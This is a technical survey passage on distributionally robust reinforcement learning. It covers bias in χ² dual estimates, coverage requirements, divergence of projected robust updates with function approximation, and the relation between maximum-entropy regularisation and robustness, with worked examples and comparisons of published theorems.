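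A dual formula expresses the minimum through the nominal kernel alone. For χ² sets the derivation takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the nominal next-state distribution for one state and action, $q$ the distribution nature chooses and $w=q/p$ the weight nature gives to each next state. Averages $\mathbb{E}$ are under $p$. The weights average 1, and the limit on the divergence becomes $\mathbb{E}[w^2]\le 1+\sigma$. For any number $\eta$,

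$$\mathbb{E}[wV]=\eta-\mathbb{E}[w(\eta-V)]\ \ge\ \eta-\mathbb{E}[w(\eta-V)_+]\ \ge\ \eta-\sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\eta-V)_+^2]}.$$

Here $(\eta-V)_+$ is the shortfall of the next state's value below $\eta$, or zero if there is no shortfall. The last step combines the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with the limit on the weights. Every $\eta$ therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the best $\eta$ gives the worst case exactly:

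$$\min_{q}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(\eta-V(s'))_+^2\right]}\right\}.$$

The search over distributions is now a search over one number, the dual variable $\eta$, but the formula contains the square root of a conditional moment, the average squared shortfall for the given state and action. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, point out that one observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the moment but not of its square root.

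Suppose an action leads to states worth 8 and 10 with equal probability and the radius is 1. The worst distribution within that radius always leads to the state worth 8, so the worst case is 8. An optimal value of the dual variable is $\eta=10$. The squared shortfalls are then 4 and 0, their average is 2 and the root of that is 1.41, so the formula gives $10-1.41\times1.41=8$. A program that takes the root after seeing a single next state gets 2 or 0 with equal probability. These roots average 1 instead of 1.41, so its estimate of the worst case averages 8.59.

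For a fixed dual variable, this error can only overstate the worst-case value, because the formula subtracts a square root and the average of square roots is never above the square root of the average. An incomplete search for the worst kernel also overstates that value, as the previous section explained, but the first error remains even if the search is perfect.

Choosing the best $\eta$ anew for each sample is worse, because the robust target then becomes the ordinary one, as *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows. In the example, the estimate averages 9, the expected value under the nominal kernel. The reason can be seen in an equivalent formula from Shi and colleagues' paper, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the next state's value (capped at a chosen level), because that standard deviation is zero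 for a single sample.

Larger batches of next states reduce the bias. With $\eta$ fixed at 10, the estimate averages 8.29 for two next states and 8.03 for ten. But every next state in a batch has to follow the same state and action, and a robot that moves on after every step can't supply such a batch.

### Ways to remove the bias

Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias by using batches of random size. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) applies it to KL sets, whose dual formula contains the logarithm of an average. For each update, the program draws a random level $n$ with probability $g(1-g)^n$ and $2^{n+1}$ next states. It computes the worst case from the whole batch and subtracts the average of the worst cases computed from each half. It then divides this difference by the probability of the level and adds the value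 of a single next state.

On average, the difference at level 0 corrects for the step from one sample to two, the difference at level 1 for the step from two to four, and so on. Dividing by the probabilities gives each correction its full weight, so the expected total is the exact worst case. If $g$ is above one half, the average batch has $2g/(2g-1)$ next states, or six when $g=0.6$. An earlier version by Liu and coauthors used values of $g$ below one half, which make the expected number of next states infinite. Wang and colleagues' sample bound is finite but grows with $\underline{p}^{-6}$, which is a million when the smallest transition probability is 0.1. Wang and colleagues' method also needs a simulator that can repeat any state and action.

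Moment tracking needs only one continuing trajectory. Liang and colleagues keep running averages of powers of the shortfall for every state and action, and apply the root to these averages. The averages change fastest, the dual variable more slowly and the values slowest, so each quantity can settle before the next one moves much. They prove that the values converge to the robust optimum as the number of steps goes to infinity, but they don't establish how many steps are needed for a given accuracy. Mandal and colleagues note that the proof assumes a smoothness condition on the updates that is not guaranteed to hold. The update of the dual variable contains a ratio of two moments, which becomes 0/0 when the dual variable equals the lowest value the next state can have.

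Mandal and colleagues avoid the root altogether, using the identity

$$\sqrt{z}=\min_{u>0}\left\{\frac{z}{2u}+\frac{u}{2}\right\}.$$

For a fixed $u$ the right-hand side is linear in $z$, so one sample gives an unbiased estimate. In the example, with $u=1.41$, the squared shortfalls 0 and 4 give 0.71 and 2.12, which average to the correct value, 1.41. The program has to learn $u$ along with the dual variable. If it learns either badly, the expected estimate of the worst case is too low, which is the safer error. The updates divide by $u^2$, so the program keeps $u$ above a small floor $\ell$, which lowers the estimate by at most $\sqrt{1+\sigma}\,\ell/2$. The paper proves a finite-time error bound for values built from linear features.

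*Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the objective. It takes the worst case over all distributions, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the divergence. The dual formula then contains a plain average, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased gradient. For every radius, there is a $\lambda$ with the same optimal value from a given starting distribution. The theorem doesn't give its value, so a user who picks a $\lambda$ doesn't know the corresponding radius.

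### Data without a simulator that can start anywhere

A fixed dataset may contain many transitions for some state-action pairs and few for others. For this case, Shi and colleagues' bounds replace $SA$ with $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the rarest pair's share of the data. If there are 400 pairs and all are equally common, $1/\mu_{\min}$ equals $SA$ and the bound is unchanged. If one of them makes up only a millionth of the data, the bound is 2,500 times larger, and if one is missing, there is no guarantee.

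This condition, called uniform coverage, is stronger than necessary, because a pair that no good policy meets under any kernel in the set hardly matters. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, list a bound by Blanchet and coauthors that relies on partial coverage. Broadly, the data must cover the pairs that the best robust policy may reach under the kernels in the set. That can still be broader coverage than an ordinary problem requires. For example, records of a robot arm that always held its load firmly may be enough for learning to move the load, but they don't show what happens when the grip slips, as it may under the worst kernel.

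A learner that collects its own data can look for states missing from that data, but it can only find those it can reach in the training environment. Lu and colleagues prove that this limit can make robust learning impossible. Their example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives 0. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state, which the process never leaves under the nominal kernel. From the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$, but the learner doesn't know which action has the higher probability.

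The uncertainty set is a total-variation ball of radius $\sigma$, so the worst kernel moves the process from the good state to the bad one with probability $\sigma$. Training never visits the bad state, so the learner has to guess what to do there. The wrong action lowers the robust value by $\sigma(p-q)$. With $p=0.9$, $q=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.2$, that is a loss of 0.08, or 0.04 on average when the learner guesses. More training episodes do not reduce this loss. With a simulator that could start in the bad state, the learner could find the right action from a modest number of samples.

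Giving the training environment a tiny chance of reaching the bad state doesn't help much. Lu and colleagues note that if this chance is $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode, the learner needs a number of samples exponential in $H$. For an episode of 50 steps, $2^{H}$ is about $10^{15}$.

They also show that online learning works for total-variation sets if the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero. With non-negative rewards, this holds if there is a fail state that earns nothing and that the process never leaves. The worst-case transitions then move probability straight to the fail state, which the learner already knows has value zero, so states that training never reaches no longer matter. Under this condition, their algorithm, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, needs $\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to constants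 and logarithms.

A χ² or KL set avoids the problem of having no data at all, because nature can only reweight outcomes that have positive nominal probability, but rare outcomes remain a problem. Lu and colleagues mention later work by He and coauthors and by Ghosh and coauthors (2025) on online learning with sets other than total variation.

### What a deep training run can check

An engineer can count the transitions in a run, but no practical run could meet the tabular thresholds for a task like the robot arm's. If each of the arm's twelve state variables is divided into 20 levels, drawing one sample per state at a million samples per second would take 130 years.

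Some conditions are easy to check. The code shows whether the program applies a square root or logarithm to a single sample. If the simulator can return to a stored state, an engineer can draw many next states from that state and measure the bias. The task's definition shows whether there is a fail state and whether rewards can be negative.

Repeating one step several times from the same state with the same action is also a useful check. If the next state is always the same, the simulator is deterministic, and a χ² or KL set around its kernel contains no other kernel, however large the radius. A method that solved this robust problem exactly would therefore return an ordinary optimal policy for the simulator. For example, if an arm is simulated with a 2 kg load, the set excludes the kernel for a 3 kg load that moves the arm differently.

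The engineer can partly check coverage by running the policy with other loads and seeing whether it reaches states that are missing from the training data. Any such state shows that coverage is incomplete, but coverage may be incomplete even if none appears, because the worst kernel may lead elsewhere. Shi and colleagues' theorem requires any planning method to produce a nearly optimal policy for the estimated problem, and the run can't confirm that its policy meets this requirement. Robust value iteration meets it because the operator is a contraction, whereas a network's training loss gives no comparable bound.

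## What is proved when values are approximated by features or networks

The theorems so far assume that values are stored in a table, with one entry per state. Problems with too many states for a table need a more compact representation. In linear function approximation, the analyst picks a few features of each state, such as the arm's joint angles and their squares. The program learns one weight per feature and estimates the state's value as the weighted sum of its features. A neural network learns the features as well as the weights. Neither method can represent most value functions exactly, and this alone can stop robust value iteration from converging.

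### How projection undoes the contraction

After a robust Bellman update, the features or network usually can't represent the new values exactly, so the program replaces them with the closest values they can represent. This replacement is called a projection. "Closest" normally means the smallest average squared error, with each state weighted by how often it appears in the data, because regression on samples minimises that error. The robust update shrinks the largest error over all states, and the projection never increases the average squared error, but each step can increase the error that the other controls.

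Suppose there are two states and one feature, which equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. A weight $w$ gives the values $w$ and $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the true robust value is zero in both states, and $w=0$ represents it exactly. Under the nominal kernel, the process moves to each state with probability one half, so both states appear equally often in the data. The uncertainty set contains every distribution over the two states, as a χ² set of radius 1 does here. The discount factor is 0.9.

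If the program starts from $w=-1$, the values are −1 and −2. The worst kernel always leads to the second state, so the robust update gives 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 in both states. The closest values of the form $w$ and $2w$ are −1.08 and −2.16.

| | First state | Second state | Largest error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| After the robust update | −1.8 | −1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
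| After the projection | −1.08 | −2.16 | 2.16 | 1.71 |

The update lowers the largest error but raises the root-mean-square error, and the projection then lowers the root-mean-square error but raises the largest. Both errors grow by 8% each round, and after 100 rounds the values are about −2,200 and −4,400. More data would not help, because the calculation contains no sampling error.

If the update used the nominal kernel instead of the worst one, each round would multiply the weight by 0.81 and the values would converge to zero. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the projected update contracts when the data come from the policy and kernel being evaluated. In a robust problem, the data come from the nominal kernel but the update uses the worst one. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) therefore calls robust evaluation "off-transition-kernel" and compares it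 to off-policy learning, in which the data come from a different policy and the same kind of divergence can occur. Importance sampling, which reweights samples by the ratio of the two probabilities, cannot fix this because the transition kernel is unknown.

Sampling noise is a smaller obstacle. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) surveys algorithms that repeatedly apply a noisy version of an update. If the noise-free update contracts in some norm, the mean squared error falls at a known rate. With a small constant step size, for example, the error falls geometrically to a level proportional to the step size. But in the robust problem with features, the update combined with the projection may not contract in any norm.

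### A limit of 1/γ on every transition

Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, found conditions under which the combined step does contract. The main one already appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013). Let $\hat P$ be the kernel that produced the data and $\pi$ the policy to evaluate. For some number $\beta$ below 1, every kernel $P$ in the uncertainty set must satisfy

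$$\gamma\,P(s'|s,\pi(s))\ \le\ \beta\,\hat P(s'|s,\pi(s))$$

for all states $s$ and $s'$. In other words, nature may not raise the probability of any transition by a factor of $1/\gamma$ or more.

The proof starts like the earlier contraction argument. In any state, the worst-case updates of two value tables, $v$ and $w$, differ by at most $\gamma$ times the expected difference between them at the next state, under some kernel in the set. By the condition, this is at most $\beta$ times the expected difference under $\hat P$. The proof then averages the squared differences over all states, weighted by how often each state occurs in the long run under $\hat P$. One more step under $\hat P$ leaves those frequencies unchanged, so taking the expectation cannot increase the average. The robust update therefore shrinks the weighted average squared difference as well as the largest difference. The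 projection never increases this average, so it still shrinks when the update is followed by the projection.

The condition leaves little room for robustness. At a discount factor of 0.99, an event with a nominal probability of 0.10 may rise only to about 0.101, and an event with probability zero must stay impossible. Over 100 steps, any given sequence of states can become at most 2.73 times as likely. The error bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-\beta)$, so it gets worse as the uncertainty set approaches the largest size the condition allows. This factor is 100 when the set contains only the nominal model and 198 when probabilities can rise by 0.5% of their nominal values.

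The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state example, it requires that nature cannot raise the second state's probability from 0.5 to 0.556 or more, but the values diverge only if nature can raise it above 0.852. Tamar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no weaker condition that would work for general features. They also showed that storing exact values for the states where the condition fails does not always prevent divergence. In their example, the condition fails in a single state whose value is stored exactly, and the iteration can still diverge.

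One exception to the limit is a transition into a terminal state, where the value is known to be zero and so adds no error. In optimal stopping problems, where the only decision is when to end the process, this means that the condition holds for every policy if it holds for the policy that never stops. Tamar and colleagues used this to price options to sell an asset at a fixed price before a deadline. They estimated the probability of a price rise from limited simulated data, used a confidence interval as the uncertainty set and repeated the experiment 200 times. The robust policy earned more than the ordinary one in the lower percentiles of the payoff and less in the higher ones.

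The other exception is an approximation called an averager, which computes every value as a weighted average of values at chosen points, as interpolation on a grid does. Averaging never increases the largest error, so the combined step contracts for every rectangular set. If the two states in the example shared one value, each round would multiply it by 0.9. But a grid needs many points when a state has many components. The arm's twelve variables at 20 levels each would again require $20^{12}$ points. Neural networks and most linear features are not averagers.

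*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) extended robust Q-learning and related methods to function approximation in two ways. The first uses projection onto linear features. The paper notes that, even without robustness, convergence results for projected methods exist only for linear families. The second follows the gradient of an error measure, which also works for smooth nonlinear families. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* also uses a gradient method, with linear features. According to Mandal and colleagues, this method converges to a stationary point of an error measure for one fixed policy. At such a point, small changes to the weights no longer reduce the error to first order, but the error may still be large. The theorem does not address the optimal robust policy.

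### Theorems that avoid the 1/γ condition

Zhou and coauthors (2023) proposed two families of uncertainty sets and proved finite-time bounds for a robust actor-critic method. One family requires a simulator that can draw several next states from the same state and action. The other depends on the chosen features. Li and colleagues point out that both families need sets whose size is of order $1-\gamma$. For the feature-based family, Mandal and colleagues give a sufficient radius proportional to $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 0.11 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. Tamar and colleagues' condition limits the relative increase in a probability to the same quantity. Both limits arise for a similar reason: the projected update shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma$ under the nominal kernel, which leaves a margin of $1-\gamma$ for nature's changes.

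The policy guarantee of Zhou and coauthors also relies on a version of the 1/γ condition, which they say cannot be guaranteed uniformly for the usual divergence balls. For χ² sets, no positive radius σ satisfies the condition for all events, because an event's probability can rise from $p$ to as much as $p+\sqrt{\sigma p(1-p)}$, and the relative increase is greatest for rare events. At a discount factor of 0.99, the radius must be below about 0.00001 for an event with probability 0.1, and below about 0.0000001 for an event with probability 0.001.

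Mandal and colleagues keep the χ² set, allow any radius and any discount factor below 1, and give up the contraction of the combined step. Their algorithm learns a Q-function, which assigns a value to every state and action, and it works in blocks. At the start of a block it freezes a copy of the current Q-function. It uses $N$ transitions to learn the dual variable and the scale that replace the square root in the χ² dual formula, then $K$ more transitions to fit new weights to the resulting targets. The copy changes only when the block ends. Each block is therefore an ordinary regression with fixed targets, and the proof compares its result with the exact robust update, which does contract in the largest error. If $e_t$ is the expected largest error after block $t$, then

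$$e_{t+1}\ \le\ \gamma e_t+\text{estimation error}+\mathcal{E}_Q.$$

The term $\mathcal{E}_Q$ is the largest gap between an exact robust update and its projection, over all states, all actions and all functions in the family. The program also clips every value to the possible range, from $-1/(1-\gamma)$ to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With frozen targets, the values in the two-state example still grow in magnitude until clipping stops them. They settle at −5.4 and −10, although the true values are zero. Here $\mathcal{E}_Q$ is 3.6, and the recursion multiplies it by up to $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. The theorem therefore bounds the error by 36, but the values cannot be wrong by more than 10. The bound is true but useless, because the difficulty is now in the approximation error instead of the convergence argument.

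If the approximation errors are small enough, a trajectory of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ transitions is sufficient for an expected error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error multiplies this bound by 64, compared with four for the tabular bounds of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The exponent is high because the floor $\ell$, which keeps the scale away from zero, has to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and the gradients can grow like $1/\ell^2$. This is an upper bound, so fewer transitions may be enough.

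The approximation requirement may be harder to meet than the sample requirement. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so returns lie between −10 and 10, and the user wants a policy whose robust value is within 1 of the optimum. By Mandal and colleagues' bound for the greedy policy, the Q-function can then have an error of at most 0.05, and their sample theorem requires $\mathcal{E}_Q$ to be at most 0.00125. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and data in which every state-action pair keeps recurring.

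Li and colleagues obtain a better rate by limiting nature to a mixture of $K$ given kernels in each state. The states may be continuous, but the number of actions is finite. The method needs samples from each kernel, but not a formula for it. Once the mixture is fixed, the program solves an ordinary evaluation problem using samples from the kernel it is evaluating, which removes the mismatch between data and update that caused the divergence. The method finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, the best possible order, and places no special limit on the discount factor or the size of the uncertainty set. With linear features, the result holds up to the approximation error.

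For the arm, an engineer could supply simulators for loads of 1, 2 and 3 kg. A mixture of the 2 kg and 3 kg kernels picks one of the two at random and moves the arm as that load would. If the simulators are deterministic, a 2.6 kg load moves the arm to a point in between, so its kernel is not in the set. Li and colleagues suggest a similar grid for stock control, with kernels for low, normal and peak demand, and write that the resulting policy is "in some sense" robust to all demand rates, but the guarantee covers only mixtures of those kernels.

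### What the function family must contain

General function classes, which include neural networks, need stronger assumptions. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, study a learner that collects its own data in episodes of $H$ steps. Its regret is the total amount by which the robust values of the policies it used fall short of the optimum. They prove that after $K$ episodes the regret is at most of order

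$$\sqrt{d\,H^2B^2K}+\varepsilon^{\text{dual}},$$

up to logarithms, so the average loss per episode falls roughly like $1/\sqrt K$. Here $B$ depends on the uncertainty set, and $d$, the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest sequence of data distributions in which each can still reveal an error that the earlier ones missed. The number of states does not appear.

Theorems of this kind usually rest on some combination of three assumptions:

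- Realisability means that the family contains the optimal robust Q-function.
- Completeness means that the robust Bellman update of every function in the family is also in the family.
- Exact minimisation means that the program finds the function with the smallest error on its data, or all functions close to it.

The two-state example satisfies realisability, since $w=0$ is the right answer, but it violates completeness. The robust update turns the values −1 and −2 into −1.8 and −1.8, which no weight can represent. Mandal and colleagues likewise note that their $\mathcal{E}_Q$ can be nonzero even if the family contains the optimal robust Q-function.

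A larger family is more likely to contain the right answer, but it isn't always closer to being complete, because it must also contain the update of every function added. In the example, the family that contains only the zero function is complete, since the update of zero is zero. Adding all the multiples of (1, 2) makes it incomplete, while the full set of tables is complete again. Robustness can make completeness harder to achieve because, as Ghosh and colleagues explain, the robust value function may have no compact representation even when the ordinary one does.

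Ghosh and colleagues assume completeness for the values. They also assume that a second family contains a nearly optimal dual function for every candidate Q-function and every policy, with an error of at most $\varepsilon^{\text{dual}}$. Their algorithm finds the best dual function for each candidate Q-function and keeps all candidates whose squared error is within a tolerance of the smallest. It then follows the candidate with the highest predicted return.

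No computer can carry out this procedure as written with a neural network. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, on balancing a pole on a cart, uses networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. Such a Q-network has 17,410 parameters, so at 32 bits each there are $2^{557{,}120}$ possible networks. The number of samples in the theorem grows only with the logarithm of this count, but the bound is still about $4\times10^{16}$ transitions for a total-variation set of radius 0.5, episodes of 500 steps and a robust value within 50 of the optimum, even with a dimension of 1 and without the constants. The experiment used at most 250,000 transitions.

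The program in the experiment is also a different algorithm. It explores by taking occasional random actions, stores its transitions for reuse and improves its networks by gradient steps, rather than keeping a set of candidates. When Ghosh and colleagues compared it with a tabular method that solves the robust equations, it often had the higher return at the same radius. No policy can exceed the optimal robust value, but the network could still have higher returns in these tests because they used particular disturbances and a table can only approximate the cart's continuous states. The result is encouraging for those disturbances but does not show that the network came close to the robust optimum.

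Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, analyze a method closer to the deep methods in use. Their critic is a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Their actor is a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random start. A second diffusion model, fitted once to a fixed dataset, stands in for the nominal kernel. Under conditions on coverage and smoothness, they bound the robust return of the final policy for four kinds of uncertainty set. They derive the approximation property they need from the smoothness conditions instead of assuming completeness without restriction.

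When there are many variables, knowing that a function is smooth helps much less than knowing a good family of functions to fit. If all we know about a function of $D$ variables is that its slope is bounded, the squared error of the best possible regression from $n$ noisy samples falls in general like $n^{-2/(D+2)}$. The arm has twelve state variables and six torques, so $D$ is 18 and the rate is $n^{-0.1}$. Halving the squared error therefore takes 1,024 times as much data. In the version of their analysis with independent data, Huang and colleagues also keep only one transition from each run of the current policy, whereas practical programs keep them all.

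The table sets out the main results.

| Result | Uncertainty set | Data | Main conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamar and colleagues | Rectangular, with every probability rising by less than a factor of $1/\gamma$ | Long trajectory, with the set known | Linear features | Evaluation of a fixed policy converges |
| Zhou and coauthors | Two special families, with size of order $1-\gamma$ | Samples from a nominal simulator | A version of the $1/\gamma$ condition for the policy bound | Finite-time bound for the policy |
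| Mandal and colleagues | χ², any radius | One continuing trajectory | Linear features, small approximation errors | Error $\varepsilon$ after about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ transitions |
| Li and colleagues | Mixtures of $K$ kernels | Samples from each kernel | Finitely many actions | $\varepsilon$-optimal policy from about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, up to approximation error |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Total variation, χ² or KL | Online episodes | Completeness, dual realisability, exact minimisation | Regret of order $\sqrt K$ |
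| Huang and colleagues | Wasserstein, total variation, KL or χ² | Fixed dataset and fresh data for each policy | Coverage, smoothness | Finite-sample bound for the final policy |

### Representing a function and finding it

Ghosh and colleagues call their assumption about the dual variables "not restrictive" because deep or wide networks can approximate any integrable function. Approximation theorems show that for each such function and each tolerance, some network approximates the function within that tolerance. They don't show that one network of practical size is enough for every candidate Q-function and every policy, as the assumption requires. A larger network makes a good approximation more likely, but it also increases the logarithmic term in the sample bound. The theorems also don't establish completeness, which concerns the updates of every function the value network can represent.

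Even if the right parameters exist, training may not find them. For example, a single ReLU with one parameter $w$ computes $\max(0,wx)$, and $w=1$ perfectly fits the target $x$ on positive inputs. If training starts at $w=-1$, however, the output is zero for every positive input and stays zero when $w$ changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and $w$ never moves. Large networks usually train much better than this, but a proof that requires the exact minimum cannot rely on what usually happens. Mandal and colleagues say that with neural networks their method becomes a nonconvex problem outside their analysis. Huang and colleagues' bounds include separate terms for critic estimation error, uncertainty in the nominal model and the effect of regularisation, but none for training that stops at a poor solution.

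The bound in Mandal and colleagues' theorem is hard to evaluate for a trained network. It includes three approximation errors, for the Q-function, the dual variable and the scale. Calculating the first, $\mathcal{E}_Q$, requires the exact robust update of every function in the family, in every state. This in turn requires the nominal kernel and an exact solution of the inner minimum, and an engineer who had both for every state would have little need for the approximation. Sampling some functions and states can give a lower bound on the error, but an upper bound requires all of them.

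The training loss doesn't bound $\mathcal{E}_Q$ either, because the loss is an average over the data and $\mathcal{E}_Q$ is a maximum. With a discount factor of 0.99, an approximation error of 0.001 adds at most 0.1 to the error of the Q-function, and an approximation error of 1 can add 100. If the engineer can't tell which applies, the theorem gives no lower bound on the network's robust value. It does show what the error depends on and which parts shrink with more data.

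### Mandal and colleagues' two experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested their method on one task that their theory covers and one that it doesn't. The first is a small grid in which the agent walks from the lower left corner to the lower right, with a cliff between them. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling off the cliff and −0.01 for every other step. After reaching the goal or falling, the agent returns to the start and continues. With probability $p$, one of the three other moves replaces the chosen one. Training used $p=0.10$, a discount factor of 0.9 and a χ² radius of 0.10, which allows $p$ to rise to about 0.195.

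The experiment used one feature per state-action pair, so the Q-function was in effect a table and projection added no error. Each run used a single trajectory of 6 million transitions. Because the grid is small, Mandal and colleagues could compute the robust optimum almost exactly, and the learned Q-function approached it. Floors of 0.1 and 0.3 gave smaller final errors than a floor of 1, as the theorem suggests. The ordinary learner did better near $p=0.10$, but the robust learner stayed closer to the robust optimum at the higher values of $p$ in the set. The robust learner also learned a route that avoids the cliff. The experiment therefore supports the claims about sampling and the floor, but it does not test the approximation errors.

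In the second experiment, a motor must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The controller chooses a torque of −2, 0 or 2, and the simulator reverses each non-zero torque with probability $p$. Training again used $p=0.10$, now with a discount factor of 0.99 and a radius of 0.25, which lets $p$ rise to 0.25. That is 2.5 times the nominal probability, whereas the 1/γ condition would allow about 1.01 times.

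All the methods started from the same network, trained for 150,000 steps with Double DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method. One copy then continued training with ordinary targets and two with robust targets. One robust version computed the dual variable and the scale as linear functions of the features in the Q-network's last hidden layer, and the other used separate neural networks for them. Mandal and colleagues tuned the settings on five random seeds and reported results for ten others, with 100 test episodes per seed.

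At $p=0.25$, the two robust versions beat the ordinary one by 129 and 125 points per episode, with 95% intervals of 95 to 164 and 86 to 165. The differences were small with no reversals or only 5%. The shared starting point and separate seeds make this good evidence that the robust targets helped when reversals were more frequent. Mandal and colleagues say their finite-time theory does not cover the experiment, because the features change during training, the program reuses stored transitions and the auxiliary networks make the optimisation nonconvex.

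Apart from sampling error, the return at $p=0.25$ is also only an upper bound on each network's robust value for the rectangular set, because the tests used the same reversal probability in every state. With a rectangular set, nature can choose the probability separately in each state, so it could reverse the torque a quarter of the time where that does harm and never where it would help.

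## Proofs that link regularised training to robustness

Searching for a worst-case kernel at every update is slow, and training an adversary to find one can be unstable. Regularised training avoids both problems by running in the ordinary simulator and adding a bonus or penalty to the objective. Several papers prove that such an objective equals a robust objective or bounds it from below, which would make some standard deep methods robust as they are.

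The best-known case is the entropy bonus. The entropy of a policy in a state is $\mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and $\log A$ if it takes all $A$ actions equally often. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises

$$J(\pi;P,r)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right]$$

over episodes of $T$ steps, where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used deep method, trains its networks on this objective.

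### Entropy and uncertain rewards

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) links the entropy objective to problems with variable rewards. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extends the link to uncertain dynamics, with a proof that starts from the reward case.

One of their examples has a single choice between two actions, with rewards 2 and 1. With $\alpha=1$, the best policy takes them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose nature can subtract $\Delta_a$ from the reward of action $a$, as long as the average of $e^{\Delta_a}$ over the actions is at most 1. The worst case for this policy cuts the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, making both 1.62. No policy can guarantee more than 1.62, and always taking the first action guarantees only 1.31.

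In general, the worst case over such a set is the expected return plus the entropy, minus $\log A$ for each step. The last term is constant, so the same policy maximises the entropy objective. The theorem as printed omits the constant and equates the worst case with the entropy objective, which is 2.31 in the example, higher than the reward for either action. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, give the set for which this equality holds exactly. It contains only rewards that exceed the original ones by at least $\log(1/\pi(a))$, so none is lower than the original. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, restore the constants and note that earlier formulas neglected either $\alpha$ or the size of the set.

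With several states, nature's limit applies to an average over the states the policy visits. Nature can therefore change the reward a lot in one state and little elsewhere, and the set of allowed reward changes differs for each policy.

### Entropy and uncertain dynamics

For dynamics, the theorem requires positive rewards and a different training reward,

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(s'|s,a),$$

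where the second term is the entropy of the next state. It covers every kernel $\tilde P$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{P(s'|s_t,a)}{\tilde P(s'|s_t,a)}\right]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $P$ is the nominal kernel. A kernel uses up much of the budget $\varepsilon$ if it makes ordinary transitions rare in states the policy often visits.

The proof writes the return under $\tilde P$ as a reweighted return under $P$ and takes its logarithm. It then uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which leaves a problem like the one for rewards. With $\alpha=1$, these steps give

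$$\min_{\tilde P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\right]\ \ge\ \exp\left(J(\pi;P,\bar r)+\log T-\varepsilon\right).$$

The printed theorem omits $-\varepsilon$, and the inequality is false without it. One counterexample has a single state, two actions that each give a reward of 1, ten steps and a policy that picks each action half the time. The return is 10, or 16.9 with the entropy bonus, but the printed lower bound is 10,240. If $\varepsilon$ is set to $10\log 2$, the budget that the nominal kernel uses, the corrected bound is exactly 10. A similar bound by Ashlag and colleagues, for a bonus on the entropy of the states visited, includes $-\varepsilon$.

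The corrected inequality holds for every policy and every budget because the proof keeps the policy fixed. It is therefore a policy-level guarantee that could in principle apply to a trained network. But it is extremely weak unless the policy is close to random. If the policy in the example takes one action 90% of the time, the bound falls from 10 to 0.25. For the same policy over 100 steps, the bound is about $10^{-14}$, although the return is always 100.

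Maximising this bound can also produce a poor policy. Suppose the two actions give rewards of 1 and 10 and the episode lasts 100 steps. With only one state, nature has nothing to change, so always taking the better action guarantees a return of 1,000. The policy that maximises the entropy objective with $\bar r$ takes the better action only 50.6% of the time, and its expected return is 555. Its lower bound is 318, while the bound for always taking the better action is about $10^{-27}$. Dividing $\log r$ by $T$ has the same effect as training on $\log r$ with an entropy coefficient of $T$, here 100.

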